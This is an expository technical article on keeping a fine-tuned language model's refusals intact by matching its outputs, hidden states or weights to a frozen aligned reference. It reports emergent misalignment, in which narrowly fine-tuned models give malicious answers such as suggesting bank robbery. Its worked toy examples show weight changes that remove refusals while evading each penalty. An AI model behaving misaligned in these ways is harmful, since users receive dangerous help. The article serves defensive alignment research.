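# Matching a model's hidden states to a frozen aligned reference during further training

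## Holding a model near a frozen reference: outputs, hidden states or weights

Hidden-state matching trains a neural network further while keeping its internal activations close to those of a frozen earlier copy. The early form, less-forgetting learning, was used to train image classifiers on new material without losing what they had already learned. In language models, the goal is often to preserve a behavior, such as refusing to help with a crime, and most work on that use dates from 2025 and 2026.

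Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment. A developer trains a language model on a large body of text, then aligns it with further training on instructions and human ratings to make it more helpful and get it to refuse harmful requests. A customer then fine-tunes the aligned model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, imagine a chatbot for high school students made this way. The operator trusts the original alignment and takes no precautions. The chatbot can then produce harmful content far outside its lessons, even though nobody intended this and the training data may have contained nothing harmful.

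The fine-tuning loss leaves room for this. Qi and colleagues write fine-tuning as the search for a weight change $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta_0 + \Delta\theta),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the aligned model, $s_i$ and $u_i$ for the system prompt and user message of example $i$, and $a_i$ for the response that the customer wants. Every term concerns a response in the new dataset. If no example there asks for instructions to build a weapon, the loss puts no value on refusing such a request, and training can alter the refusal in whatever way happens to help with algebra homework.

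### Forgetting, and the field that studies it

Catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of an earlier task when a network learns a later one, was a problem for neural networks long before there were aligned chatbots. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) traces it to shared weights, since training on the later task changes weights that the earlier task depended on. Continual learning research tries to train networks on a sequence of datasets without this loss. *Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020) explains that most learning algorithms assume all data come from one fixed distribution, and that when the distribution shifts, the new data interfere with what the network has already learned.

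Lesort sorts remedies for forgetting into four families: adding new parts to the network for new tasks, regularizing to limit changes in the parts that earlier tasks relied on, storing old examples and replaying them, and using a second network to generate substitutes for the old examples. Holding a model near a frozen reference is a form of regularization, though many versions also store old inputs, as replay does.

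Besides forgetting, Qi and colleagues offer a second explanation for the lost refusals, a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in which data that reward compliance directly counteract refusal. If refusals are lost only as a side effect of training, a penalty might prevent the loss with little effect on how well the model learns the new task. But if the new data themselves teach the model to comply, anything that protects the refusals must also keep the model from learning some of what the data teach.

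Another idea from the same field is distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the responses of another, the teacher, instead of human-made labels. In the methods discussed here, the teacher is an earlier version of the student. Continual learning researchers use the term "feature distillation" for hidden-state matching, where the student reproduces the teacher's internal activations.

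### From prompt to next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard architecture, turns each token into a vector of $D$ numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

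The hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$ is the value of that sum at token $t$ after layer $l$ has added to it. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way. For an input $x$ and weights $\theta$, we write it as $h_{l,t}(x;\theta)$. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at position $t$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\le t})$. At the end of a dubious request, this distribution determines how likely the reply is to open with "I can't" rather than "Sure".

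A user sees only tokens sampled from these distributions, but the model computes much more to produce them. For example, a model with 32 layers and $D = 4{,}096$ computes 131,072 hidden-state values for each token.

To compare a model with its former self, the trainer needs the activations of both on the same text. Keeping a second full copy in memory is the obvious way and an expensive one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper, happens to offer a way around it. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction made of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ produces

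$$W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A x.$$

The rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. In GPT-3, where $D$ is 12,288, a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 4 hold 98,304 together. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the original model. $W_0$ never changes, so removing the second term at any point recovers the original model.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, use this to compute the reference's outputs by running the same batch through the network a second time with the adapter switched off. That pass also gives the reference's hidden states at every layer. It takes extra computation but hardly any memory, since no gradients flow through it. Software routinely supports this. PyTorch's *disable_adapter*, for instance, disables every adapter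 in a model while the program makes its comparison, then turns them back on.

Switching off the adapter recovers the aligned model only if the alignment is already in $W_0$. If the developer aligned the model through a LoRA adapter and the customer continues training that adapter, switching it off recovers the model from before alignment, which is the wrong reference. The developer can avoid this by merging the alignment adapter into $W_0$ before the customer adds a new one. Another option, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists for preference training, is to load two instances of the model, each with the alignment adapter. The reference should be the model as it stood when further training began, which Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* uses by default if the user supplies no other.

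### One loss, three distances

All the methods considered here add a term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta, \theta_0).$$

The first term fits the model to the new data. The second penalizes drift from the reference model $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ in whether they measure drift in the outputs, hidden states or weights.

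Output matching measures it in the next-token distributions, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t} \sum_v p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x_{\le t}) \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x_{\le t})}{p_{\theta}(v \mid x_{\le t})}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}$ is an average over inputs and positions. KL is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference gives probability 0.9 to a refusing first word and 0.1 to a complying one, and the trained model gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so a paper has to state which order it uses.

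Hidden-state matching measures the drift in the residual stream, as a squared Euclidean (L2) distance summed over some chosen set $S$ of layers:

$$D_{\text{hid}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t} \sum_{l \in S} \lVert h_{l,t}(x;\theta) - h_{l,t}(x;\theta_0) \rVert_2^2.$$

A weight penalty skips the inputs altogether and measures the distance between the parameters:

$$D_{\text{wt}} = \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2^2.$$

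With LoRA, the squared distance from the reference weights reduces to the squared size of the correction $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, summed over the adapted matrices. The best-known refinement is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which multiplies each squared difference by an estimate of how much that weight mattered to earlier tasks. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes EWC as slowing learning on the weights most relevant to the old tasks and leaving the rest freer to change.

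Output matching and hidden-state matching both compare the two models on a finite set of inputs chosen in advance, called anchor prompts. Both models process the same tokens, so each vector or distribution from one has an exact counterpart in the other. Some methods store prompts for this purpose, while others reuse the fine-tuning data, as Kaczér and colleagues do for their KL penalty. Reuse is convenient, but it puts the two terms of the loss in conflict on the same examples, because the task term pulls the response toward the customer's target while the penalty holds it where it was. Reuse also leaves the anchor set without harmful requests if the customer's data contain none.

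### The price of staying put

Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes all protection for the old behavior, while a very large $\lambda$ keeps the trained model identical to the reference, so it learns nothing. Continual-learning researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off, and they use "intransigence" for a network that keeps its old knowledge only because it can no longer learn. A low rate of forgetting therefore means little unless the model also learned the new task well.

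Choosing a good $\lambda$ does not remove the trade-off, because a plain penalty does not distinguish between wanted and unwanted changes. Kaczér and colleagues make this objection to KL, which can suppress a harmless new skill as strongly as a harmful new habit if the skill requires behavior far from the reference's. Ning and colleagues similarly object to weight penalties because a single weight contributes to many unrelated concepts, so protecting it for one concept also restricts the others. Squared distance on full hidden states has a similar problem, since it penalizes movement equally in every direction of the residual stream, whether or not that direction is related to safety.

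A value of $\lambda$ chosen for one distance also doesn't transfer to another. KL depends only on probabilities, while the squared distance between hidden states depends on the vectors' size, which varies between models and between layers of one model. Comparing penalties at equal $\lambda$ would therefore be arbitrary. The sensible approach is to set each penalty's strength so that the models learn the new task about equally well, then compare how much of the old behavior each model kept.

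### Behavior that no anchor prompt elicits

Developers want to keep a model's dispositions, which cover more than any list of responses. A disposition is a regular way of responding under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. For example, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. In the simplest philosophical analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do $M$ in condition $C$ if and only if it would do $M$ if $C$ were the case.

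Suppose a reference model refuses to help people stalk a former partner. A customer fine-tunes the model on sales conversations while matching its outputs to the reference model's on 500 anchor prompts. Most of these prompts are harmless. Some ask for malware or explosives, which the reference model refuses to provide, but none concerns stalking. After training, the two models' outputs agree closely on all 500 prompts. This agreement does not show whether the new model would still refuse to track someone's phone, because no anchor prompt tested for that refusal.

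The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples, and one of them also applies to language models. A glass in thick packing would survive a blow, but most people would still call it fragile; the packing only masks the disposition. A filter that blocks harmful replies before they reach the user masks a model's loss of refusals in much the same way. David Lewis's refinement requires the object to have some intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response. In a language model, the natural candidate is the weights, or some part of the computation they define. Hidden states are steps in that computation, so one might hope to learn more about dispositions from them than from the finished output.

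There is a decent argument that matching hidden states could preserve dispositions that matching outputs on the same finite set of prompts would not. Perhaps the model represents "this request would hurt someone" in a similar way for malware, explosives and stalking, and later layers turn that signal into a refusal. Output matching allows any internal computation that produces the right outputs on the 500 prompts, including a new one that works for malware and explosives but fails elsewhere. Hidden-state matching penalizes the new computation wherever it changes the activations, and so favors the old, shared one.

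*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat outputs and hidden states separately. A model's accuracy can drop because its internal representation has decayed or because the final layer no longer maps that representation to the right output, and output scores alone can't distinguish the two. The paper is about measuring forgetting, but a penalty computed only from outputs has the same ambiguity.

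The counterargument is that the inputs are still the same 500 prompts. Hidden states on a malware prompt show in more detail than the reply how the model handles malware prompts, but they are not a measurement of how it handles stalking prompts. If some part of the network is active only for stalking, it may leave no trace in any activation that the penalty measures, and fine-tuning can change it without increasing the penalty. How often real dispositions depend on shared parts of the network, and how often on parts that the anchor prompts never activate, is an empirical question.

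### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment makes the question pressing. It is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of subtly harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, count a response as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. They do not count a response that only expresses a wish for more power. In one of their examples, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

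The narrow training data and the broad damage look unrelated to a human reader here, so a penalty computed on the training data has to prevent changes on prompts outside that data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this spread is predictable: the closer a prompt lies to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tends to be. If they are right, the choice of anchor prompts matters a good deal, and the most useful anchors would probably be those whose hidden states lie near the new data, even if their subjects look unrelated.

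*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, that emergent misalignment is itself brittle. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent cure depended largely on differences in response length between the datasets. To show that a penalty prevents emergent misalignment, an experiment therefore needs an unpenalized run in which the misalignment clearly appears, and training data in which superficial features such as response length cannot explain the difference.

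## What each penalty constrains and what it leaves free

If matching hidden states preserves something that matching outputs does not, some change to the weights must increase the hidden-state penalty but not the output penalty. Such changes are easiest to find when they are small, because each penalty then reduces to a quadratic form, which is a sum of squares and products of the individual weight changes, each with its own coefficient. The coefficients determine which changes are penalized heavily, lightly or not at all.

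### Three quadratic forms

A small weight change $d = \theta - \theta_0$ moves the logits $z$, the scores that the model gives every token before the softmax, by about $J_z d$ at a given position. It moves the hidden states there by about $J_h d$. The Jacobians $J_z$ and $J_h$ are tables of partial derivatives. Each entry of $J_z$ is the rate at which one token's logit changes with one weight, and each entry of $J_h$ is the same rate for one number in the matched layers' hidden states.

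For hidden states, substituting $J_h d$ into the squared distance gives the answer at once. The weight penalty is already quadratic:

$$D_{\text{hid}} \approx d^\top\, \mathbb{E}[J_h^\top J_h]\, d, \qquad D_{\text{wt}} = d^\top d.$$

The outputs take one more step. KL is zero at $d = 0$ and never negative, so it has no linear term there. Its second derivative with respect to the logits is $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the reference's next-token distribution written as a vector. Therefore

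$$D_{\text{out}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[J_z^\top \left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) J_z\right] d.$$

*Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the same matrix for a single example, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) includes the factor of one half. The averaged matrix is the Fisher information matrix, which *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) identifies as the second derivative of the KL divergence.

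If the logits move by $\delta z$, then $\delta z^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\,\delta z$ is the variance of those movements, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every logit by the same amount adds no penalty, which is correct because the softmax ignores a common shift. Moving the logit of a very unlikely token adds almost no penalty.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes. If the probability of a refusing first word falls from 0.9 to 0.88, the exact KL is 0.0020 and the formula gives 0.0019. Swapping the two models changes the exact KL to 0.0021, so the order of the arguments hardly matters at this scale. For the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the formula gives 0.22, but the exact KL is 0.37.

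### Which changes are free

The output-matching penalty is zero when a weight change $d$ leaves every next-token distribution on the anchor prompts unchanged. The hidden-state penalty is zero when $d$ leaves every matched activation on those prompts unchanged. The weight penalty is zero only when $d = 0$.

Matching hidden states on a finite set of prompts can leave many weight changes unconstrained. For example, 500 anchor prompts of 50 tokens each give 25,000 positions. In a model with $D = 4{,}096$, matching the last layer at those positions fixes at most 102 million numbers. If the trainer updates 7 billion weights, at least 6.9 billion independent directions of change leave those numbers unchanged to first order. Matching all 32 layers fixes at most 3.3 billion numbers, still less than half the number of weights.

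LoRA weakens this counting argument. An adapter of rank 16 on four square attention matrices in each of 32 layers has about 17 million trainable parameters, far fewer than the 102 million constraints, so counting no longer guarantees a free direction. One may still exist, because many of the constraints may be redundant, and any part of the network that no anchor prompt activates is free regardless of the number of prompts.

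### When hidden-state matching lies in between

Hidden-state matching sits between the other two penalties in which changes it leaves free. The weight penalty leaves none free. Every change that is free under hidden-state matching is also free under output matching, but this requires matching the last layer and freezing the unembedding, the final matrix $W_U$ that turns the last hidden state into logits.

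Given both, the proof is short. Most models rescale the last hidden state before applying $W_U$. Let $u$ be the rescaled vector, and suppose the rescaling has no trainable weights, or frozen ones. Then $z = W_U u$, so a change that leaves the last hidden state alone leaves $u$, the logits and the probabilities alone too. The guarantee is also quantitative. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that the squared distance between two models' centered logits is at least twice their KL divergence, for changes of any size. If $s$ is the largest factor by which $W_U$ can stretch a vector, it follows that

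$$D_{\text{out}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta u \rVert_2^2.$$

Holding $u$ still on a prompt therefore holds the outputs still on that prompt.

If $W_U$ is also trained and is separate from the embedding matrix, swapping its rows for "I" and "Sure" could turn the start of a refusal into the start of a compliant answer without changing any hidden states on the anchor prompts. Output matching would penalize this change heavily, but hidden-state matching would not penalize it at all. A LoRA run that adapts only the layers avoids the problem because it doesn't update $W_U$.

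Dropping the last layer from the matched set weakens the penalty more. If the penalty matches only layer 16 of 32, the weights of layers 17 to 32 don't affect the matched hidden state, so their columns in $J_h$ are all zero. Training could then change those upper layers so that the model stops refusing even the anchor prompts, and the penalty would stay at zero. Gaps like this are one reason some researchers argue that constraints on weights or activations alone are insufficient.

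Matching only the last layer lets earlier layers change freely as long as later ones compensate, which they need to do only on the anchor prompts. Matching every layer constrains the hidden states throughout the model, but again only on those prompts.

### The last hidden state is nearly the output

Consider a penalty on the last layer alone, just before the frozen unembedding. Ignoring the rescaling, a drift $\delta h$ in the last hidden state moves the logits by $W_U\,\delta h$, and the two penalties become

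$$D_{\text{hid}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta h^\top \delta h\right], \qquad D_{\text{out}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta h^\top M(x)\,\delta h\right], \qquad M(x) = W_U^\top\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) W_U.$$

Matching the last hidden state and matching outputs both measure the same drift on the same prompts, and differ only in how they weight its directions. A typical vocabulary is much larger than $D$, so almost any movement of the last hidden state changes some token's probability a little. The exception is a change in the vector's length, which the rescaling can remove. Matching the last hidden state therefore leaves almost the same changes unpenalized as matching outputs does, and anything it adds must come from the weighting.

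The weighting can matter a good deal, though. With two possible tokens, $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ reduces to a factor of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.001 when the model is 99.9% sure. So output matching puts the least weight on the responses that the reference model gives most confidently, including firm refusals. Suppose the log-odds of complying (the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by that of refusing) rise from −19 to −9. The chance of compliance goes from about 6 in a billion to 1 in 8,000. The margin in favor of refusal shrinks by more than half, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0001. Squared distance on the hidden state penalizes the distance moved, regardless of how sure the model was.

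If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, their final hidden states are known to be the same up to an invertible linear map, with the opposite map applied to the unembedding. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee this. It constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose final hidden states aren't related by any linear map. The construction permutes the rows of the unembedding, so freezing $W_U$ rules it out. But very unlikely tokens still contribute almost nothing to KL when $W_U$ is frozen, and this is the underlying cause of the problem.

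The reverse guarantee in the 2026 paper is weak. If no token's probability falls below $\tau$ in either model, the squared logit distance is at most $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least about 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues also saw the effect in practice when they trained students to reproduce a teacher's image classifications. Students trained on KL matched the teacher's predictions but lost much of the linear structure of its final hidden state, so a linear classifier could no longer recover concepts that the teacher's state had encoded. Students trained on logit distance kept more of that structure. Fine-tuning probably loses less of it than distillation, because a fine-tuned model starts from the reference's weights, while a distilled student usually starts from fresh ones.

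If matching only the last hidden state beats a KL penalty, the experiment should therefore also include a run that matches logits by squared distance. If that run does equally well, the benefit came from penalizing changes that KL underweights, and matching a hidden state instead of outputs added little. The same caution applies to methods that match at the unembedding layer.

### A worked illustration

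Earlier layers are where hidden-state matching can detect something genuinely different. The following toy network is an invented illustration, small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs: $x_1$ is the strength of a user's request for help, $x_2$ the amount of content about explosives, and $x_3$ the amount about stalking. Its hidden layer has two units,

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2 + x_3,$$

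and the log-odds of complying are

$$y = h_1 - 10\max(0,\, h_2 - 1).$$

The unit $h_2$ is a shared signal of harm. It has no effect below 1 but quickly produces a refusal above 1. On a request for a bomb, $(1, 3, 0)$, $h_2$ is 3 and $y$ is −19. A request to track a former partner, $(1, 0, 3)$, also gives $y = -19$. The only anchor prompt is $(1, 0.5, 0)$, perhaps a question about the history of dynamite, which gives $h_2 = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, so the model complies with a probability of 73%.

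Consider three changes that further training might make, each on its own.

| Change | Output penalty | Hidden-state penalty | Weight penalty | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weight on $x_2$ cut from 1 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | $(1, 3, 0)$ |
| B: weight on $x_3$ cut from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $(1, 0, 3)$ |
| C: factor 10 cut to 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | both |

Change A lowers $h_2$ on the anchor prompt from 0.5 to 0.1. Both values are below the threshold, so $y$ stays at 1 and the output-matching penalty is zero. The hidden state has moved by 0.4, so the hidden-state penalty is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. On the bomb request, the change lowers $h_2$ to 0.6 and raises $y$ from −19 to 1, so the probability of compliance rises from almost zero to 73%. Hidden-state matching does what its supporters hope in this case, because it penalizes the weakening of a harm signal on a prompt where the signal was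 too faint to affect the reply.

Change B cuts the connection between stalking and the harm signal. The anchor prompt contains no stalking content, so its hidden state and output stay the same, and the model stops refusing the stalking request without any penalty. Change C leaves the harm signal intact but disconnects it from the reply. The penalty applies to $h_1$ and $h_2$, which come before the factor of 10, so hidden-state matching does not penalize this change even though the model loses every refusal.

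Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) would also fail to penalize all three changes if it estimated each weight's importance on this anchor prompt alone. EWC penalizes changes in the weights, using the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to scale the penalty on each weight by how strongly it affects the outputs. At this prompt, a small change in any of the three numbers has no effect on $y$, so the penalty is zero.

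What the penalty constrains also depends on which layer it matches. If it matched $\max(0, h_2 - 1)$ instead of $h_2$, the penalty for Change A would be zero, because that quantity is zero on the anchor prompt both before and after the change. The closer the matched layer is to the output, the more thresholds there are before it that can remove the difference.

Better anchor prompts solve much of this problem. Adding the bomb request raises the penalty on Change A to about 1.3 in KL and lets output matching detect Change C equally well, but Change B still goes unpenalized. Adding $(1, 0, 0.5)$, a harmless question that touches on stalking, gives Change B a penalty of 0.25 under hidden-state matching and still none under output matching. So output matching needs a prompt that triggers the refusal or comes close to the threshold, while hidden-state matching needs only one that activates the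 signal behind it. That could be an advantage for a developer who can list sensitive subjects but cannot write every harmful request about them. It depends on real models having graded, shared signals like $h_2$, and on the developer having thought to include stalking.

### Elastic Feature Consolidation

Ordinary hidden-state matching penalizes drift equally in every direction. A penalty based on the matrix $M(x)$ could instead weight drift by its effect on the outputs. Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2024), in *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning*, built a penalty that weights drift this way for image classifiers that learn new classes in stages and are not allowed to store old images.

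In this setting the usual penalty is feature distillation on the last hidden layer, whose activations $f(x)$ are called features. It prevented forgetting so strictly that, in the authors' tests, it behaved much like freezing every layer that computes the features after the first stage and training only the classifier on top of them. Elastic Feature Consolidation (EFC) instead computes a matrix $E$ at the end of each stage from that stage's images. For an image $x$ and a class $y$, let $g_y$ be the gradient of $\log p(y)$ with respect to the features. Then

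$$E = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y)\, g_y\, g_y^\top.$$

The gradient $g_y$ works out to $W^\top(e_y - p)$, where $W$ is the classifier's final matrix and $e_y$ has a 1 for class $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over $y$ gives $W^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$, which is $M(x)$ again. During the next stage, EFC adds to the task loss the penalty

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\delta(x)^\top\left(\lambda E + \eta I\right)\delta(x)\right],$$

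where $\delta(x)$ is the drift in the features of a new image $x$. The authors' version of the KL approximation leaves out the factor of one half, but $\lambda$ absorbs it. The small term $\eta I$ charges a little for drift in every direction, to keep the features in the region where the approximation holds. They used $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$ throughout.

The rank of $E$ is at most the number of classes minus one, so with 100 classes and 512 features, at least 413 directions carry no weight beyond $\eta$. When Magistri and colleagues added random noise to the features, noise along the directions with positive weight changed the predicted probabilities substantially, while noise along the others had no effect. After three stages, noise along the positive-weight directions reduced accuracy on the classes from all three stages.

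They then compared EFC with methods that try to keep the weights, outputs or features unchanged. EWC constrains the weights, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses output distillation, and PASS uses plain feature distillation. The figures are accuracies over all classes after the last of ten stages on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the "cold start", each stage introduces ten classes. In the "warm start", the network learns 50 classes before the ten stages begin.

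| Method | What the penalty holds still | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | weights, by importance | 31.2% | 21.1% |
| LwF | outputs | 32.8% | 20.7% |
| PASS | features, all directions equally | 30.5% | 53.4% |
| EFC | features, by effect on outputs | 43.6% | 60.9% |

EFC beats PASS by 13 points in the cold start, where the network still has most of its learning to do, and by 7 in the warm start. This fits the idea that penalizing change equally in all directions needlessly limits learning. Weighting the penalty by direction probably helps, but the table doesn't isolate its effect because the methods also differ in other ways. PASS and EFC both store a prototype for each old class (the average of its features) and use it to keep the classifier up to date, which EWC and LwF do not. EFC also has a new loss for balancing old prototypes against new images, and its penalty worked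 poorly with the standard loss. Moving the prototypes to follow the drift accounted for 4.3 of EFC's points in the cold start. A later version, *EFC++* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2025), keeps the feature penalty but retrains the classifier only after the features have settled, which raised the cold-start figure to 47.5%.

The gain may not carry over to alignment. EFC had many free directions because a classifier has fewer classes than features, but a language model has more tokens than hidden dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and hidden states with dimensions in the thousands. The weighting would still be uneven, but few directions, if any, would be completely free.

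The bigger problem is that weighting drift by its effect on present outputs removes the sensitivity to dispositions that made hidden-state matching useful. In the toy network, $h_2$ has no effect on $y$ at the anchor prompt, so a weighting computed there would give it no importance. The penalty on change A would then be only $0.1 \times 0.16 = 0.016$, all of it from the term $\eta I$. Computing the matrix on other prompts, ideally borderline ones, fixes this. At $(1, 1.1, 0)$, where $y$ is 0 and the model is equally likely to refuse or comply, drift in $h_2$ gets a weight of $0.25 \times 10^2 = 25$. At the blatant bomb request the weight is less than a millionth, because refusal is so certain that a small drift hardly alters it.

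### Re-encoding without any change in behavior

Hidden-state matching can leave harmful changes unpenalized, and it can also heavily penalize changes that don't affect behavior.

Suppose further training doubles the toy network's weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$, raises the threshold from 1 to 2, and halves the factor from 10 to 5. Since $5\max(0, 2h_2 - 2)$ equals $10\max(0, h_2 - 1)$, the network responds to every possible input exactly as before. But on the anchor prompt the second hidden unit moves from 0.5 to 1, so hidden-state matching gives a penalty of 0.25, which is more than the 0.16 it gives Change A, which destroyed a refusal. The weight penalty is even less accurate, at 28 for this harmless change and 0.64 for Change A. Output matching correctly gives the harmless change a penalty of zero.

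Transformers allow the same on a large scale. Let $Q$ be a rotation of the residual stream, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Take a block that computes $F(h) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}} h)$, where $\sigma$ is its nonlinear step. If we replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $Q W_{\text{out}}$, and give the block the rotated vector $Qh$, the two rotations cancel before the nonlinear step and the block outputs $Q F(h)$. Adding this to the block's input gives $Q(h + F(h))$, which is the original result rotated by $Q$. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this argument, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that rotating a whole language model this way, including its embeddings, leaves its outputs identical for every input sequence.

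*QuaRot* (2024) uses this kind of rotation to make language models easier to run with 4-bit numbers. The outputs stay exactly the same only if the model normalizes its vectors with RMSNorm and the adjacent matrices have absorbed any learned scaling. RMSNorm then only divides each vector by its typical size, so it commutes with rotation. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean, which treats one direction differently from the others. *ARO* (2026) found that in a small, randomly initialized transformer with LayerNorm, such a rotation shifted the predictions only very slightly.

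Rotating the hidden states can produce a large squared-distance penalty. If a rotation $Q$ turns every vector by 90 degrees, then $\lVert Qh - h \rVert^2 = 2\lVert h \rVert^2$. Setting the hidden state to zero would give a penalty of $\lVert h \rVert^2$, half as much.

A fine-tuned model is unlikely to rotate its whole residual stream, however. It starts in the reference's coordinates, and training on an ordinary task does not push it to leave them. If the unembedding is frozen, a complete rotation would also scramble the logits, because nothing would undo it at the end. LoRA limits rotation further, because rotating the input of a matrix changes that matrix by $W(Q^\top - I)$, and a rank-16 adapter can generally produce such a change only for a rotation in at most eight planes of the stream. A partial re-encoding is still possible, in which a few layers change how they pass a signal among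 themselves and later layers remove it before the unembedding. The penalty discourages this even when it would help with the new task, so the practical downside is probably slower learning.

An alternative is a measure that ignores rotation, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between prompts in the two models. CKA does not penalize harmless rotations, but it also misses harmful ones. If training rotates the hidden states at one layer and the layers above do not adjust, those layers can no longer process their inputs correctly and refusals may fail, yet CKA would still show a perfect match. A penalty that ignores rotation therefore has to be combined with output matching, whereas raw squared distance penalizes both kinds of rotation.

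## Less-forgetting learning: matching the last feature layer

The simplest form of hidden-state matching compares the two networks only at the last layer before the output. Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016) proposed it for image classifiers in *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and named it less-forgetting learning. The same four authors tested it more widely in *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

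Less-forgetting learning addresses a problem called domain expansion. A network already classifies one kind of image, the old domain, and must learn to classify a new kind that shows the same classes. The old images are no longer available. After training on the new images alone, the network should classify both kinds correctly without being told which domain an image comes from. The paper gives the example of an object recognizer in a robot or a phone that was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and fails in some real lighting conditions. Retraining on the failures helps in those conditions, but the network loses some of what it learned from ImageNet.

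### The loss and the frozen classifier

As with Elastic Feature Consolidation (EFC), the penalty acts on the features $f(x;\theta)$ of an image $x$. The final layer's weights turn these features into class scores and so determine the decision boundaries, the surfaces in feature space where the predicted class changes.

Jung and colleagues wanted further training to leave the decision boundaries unchanged and to keep the features of images from the old domain nearly the same. If both hold, the predictions on those images hardly change.

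Freezing the final layer secures the boundaries. Keeping the features in place is harder, because the trainer has no old images on which to measure them. The authors measure them on the new images instead, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x;\theta) + \lambda_e \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x;\theta_0) - f(x;\theta) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the new labels and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the old network. Training begins with a copy of the old network whose final layer is frozen. At each step the trainer draws a small batch of new images, runs it through both networks, and updates the lower layers of the copy to reduce the loss.

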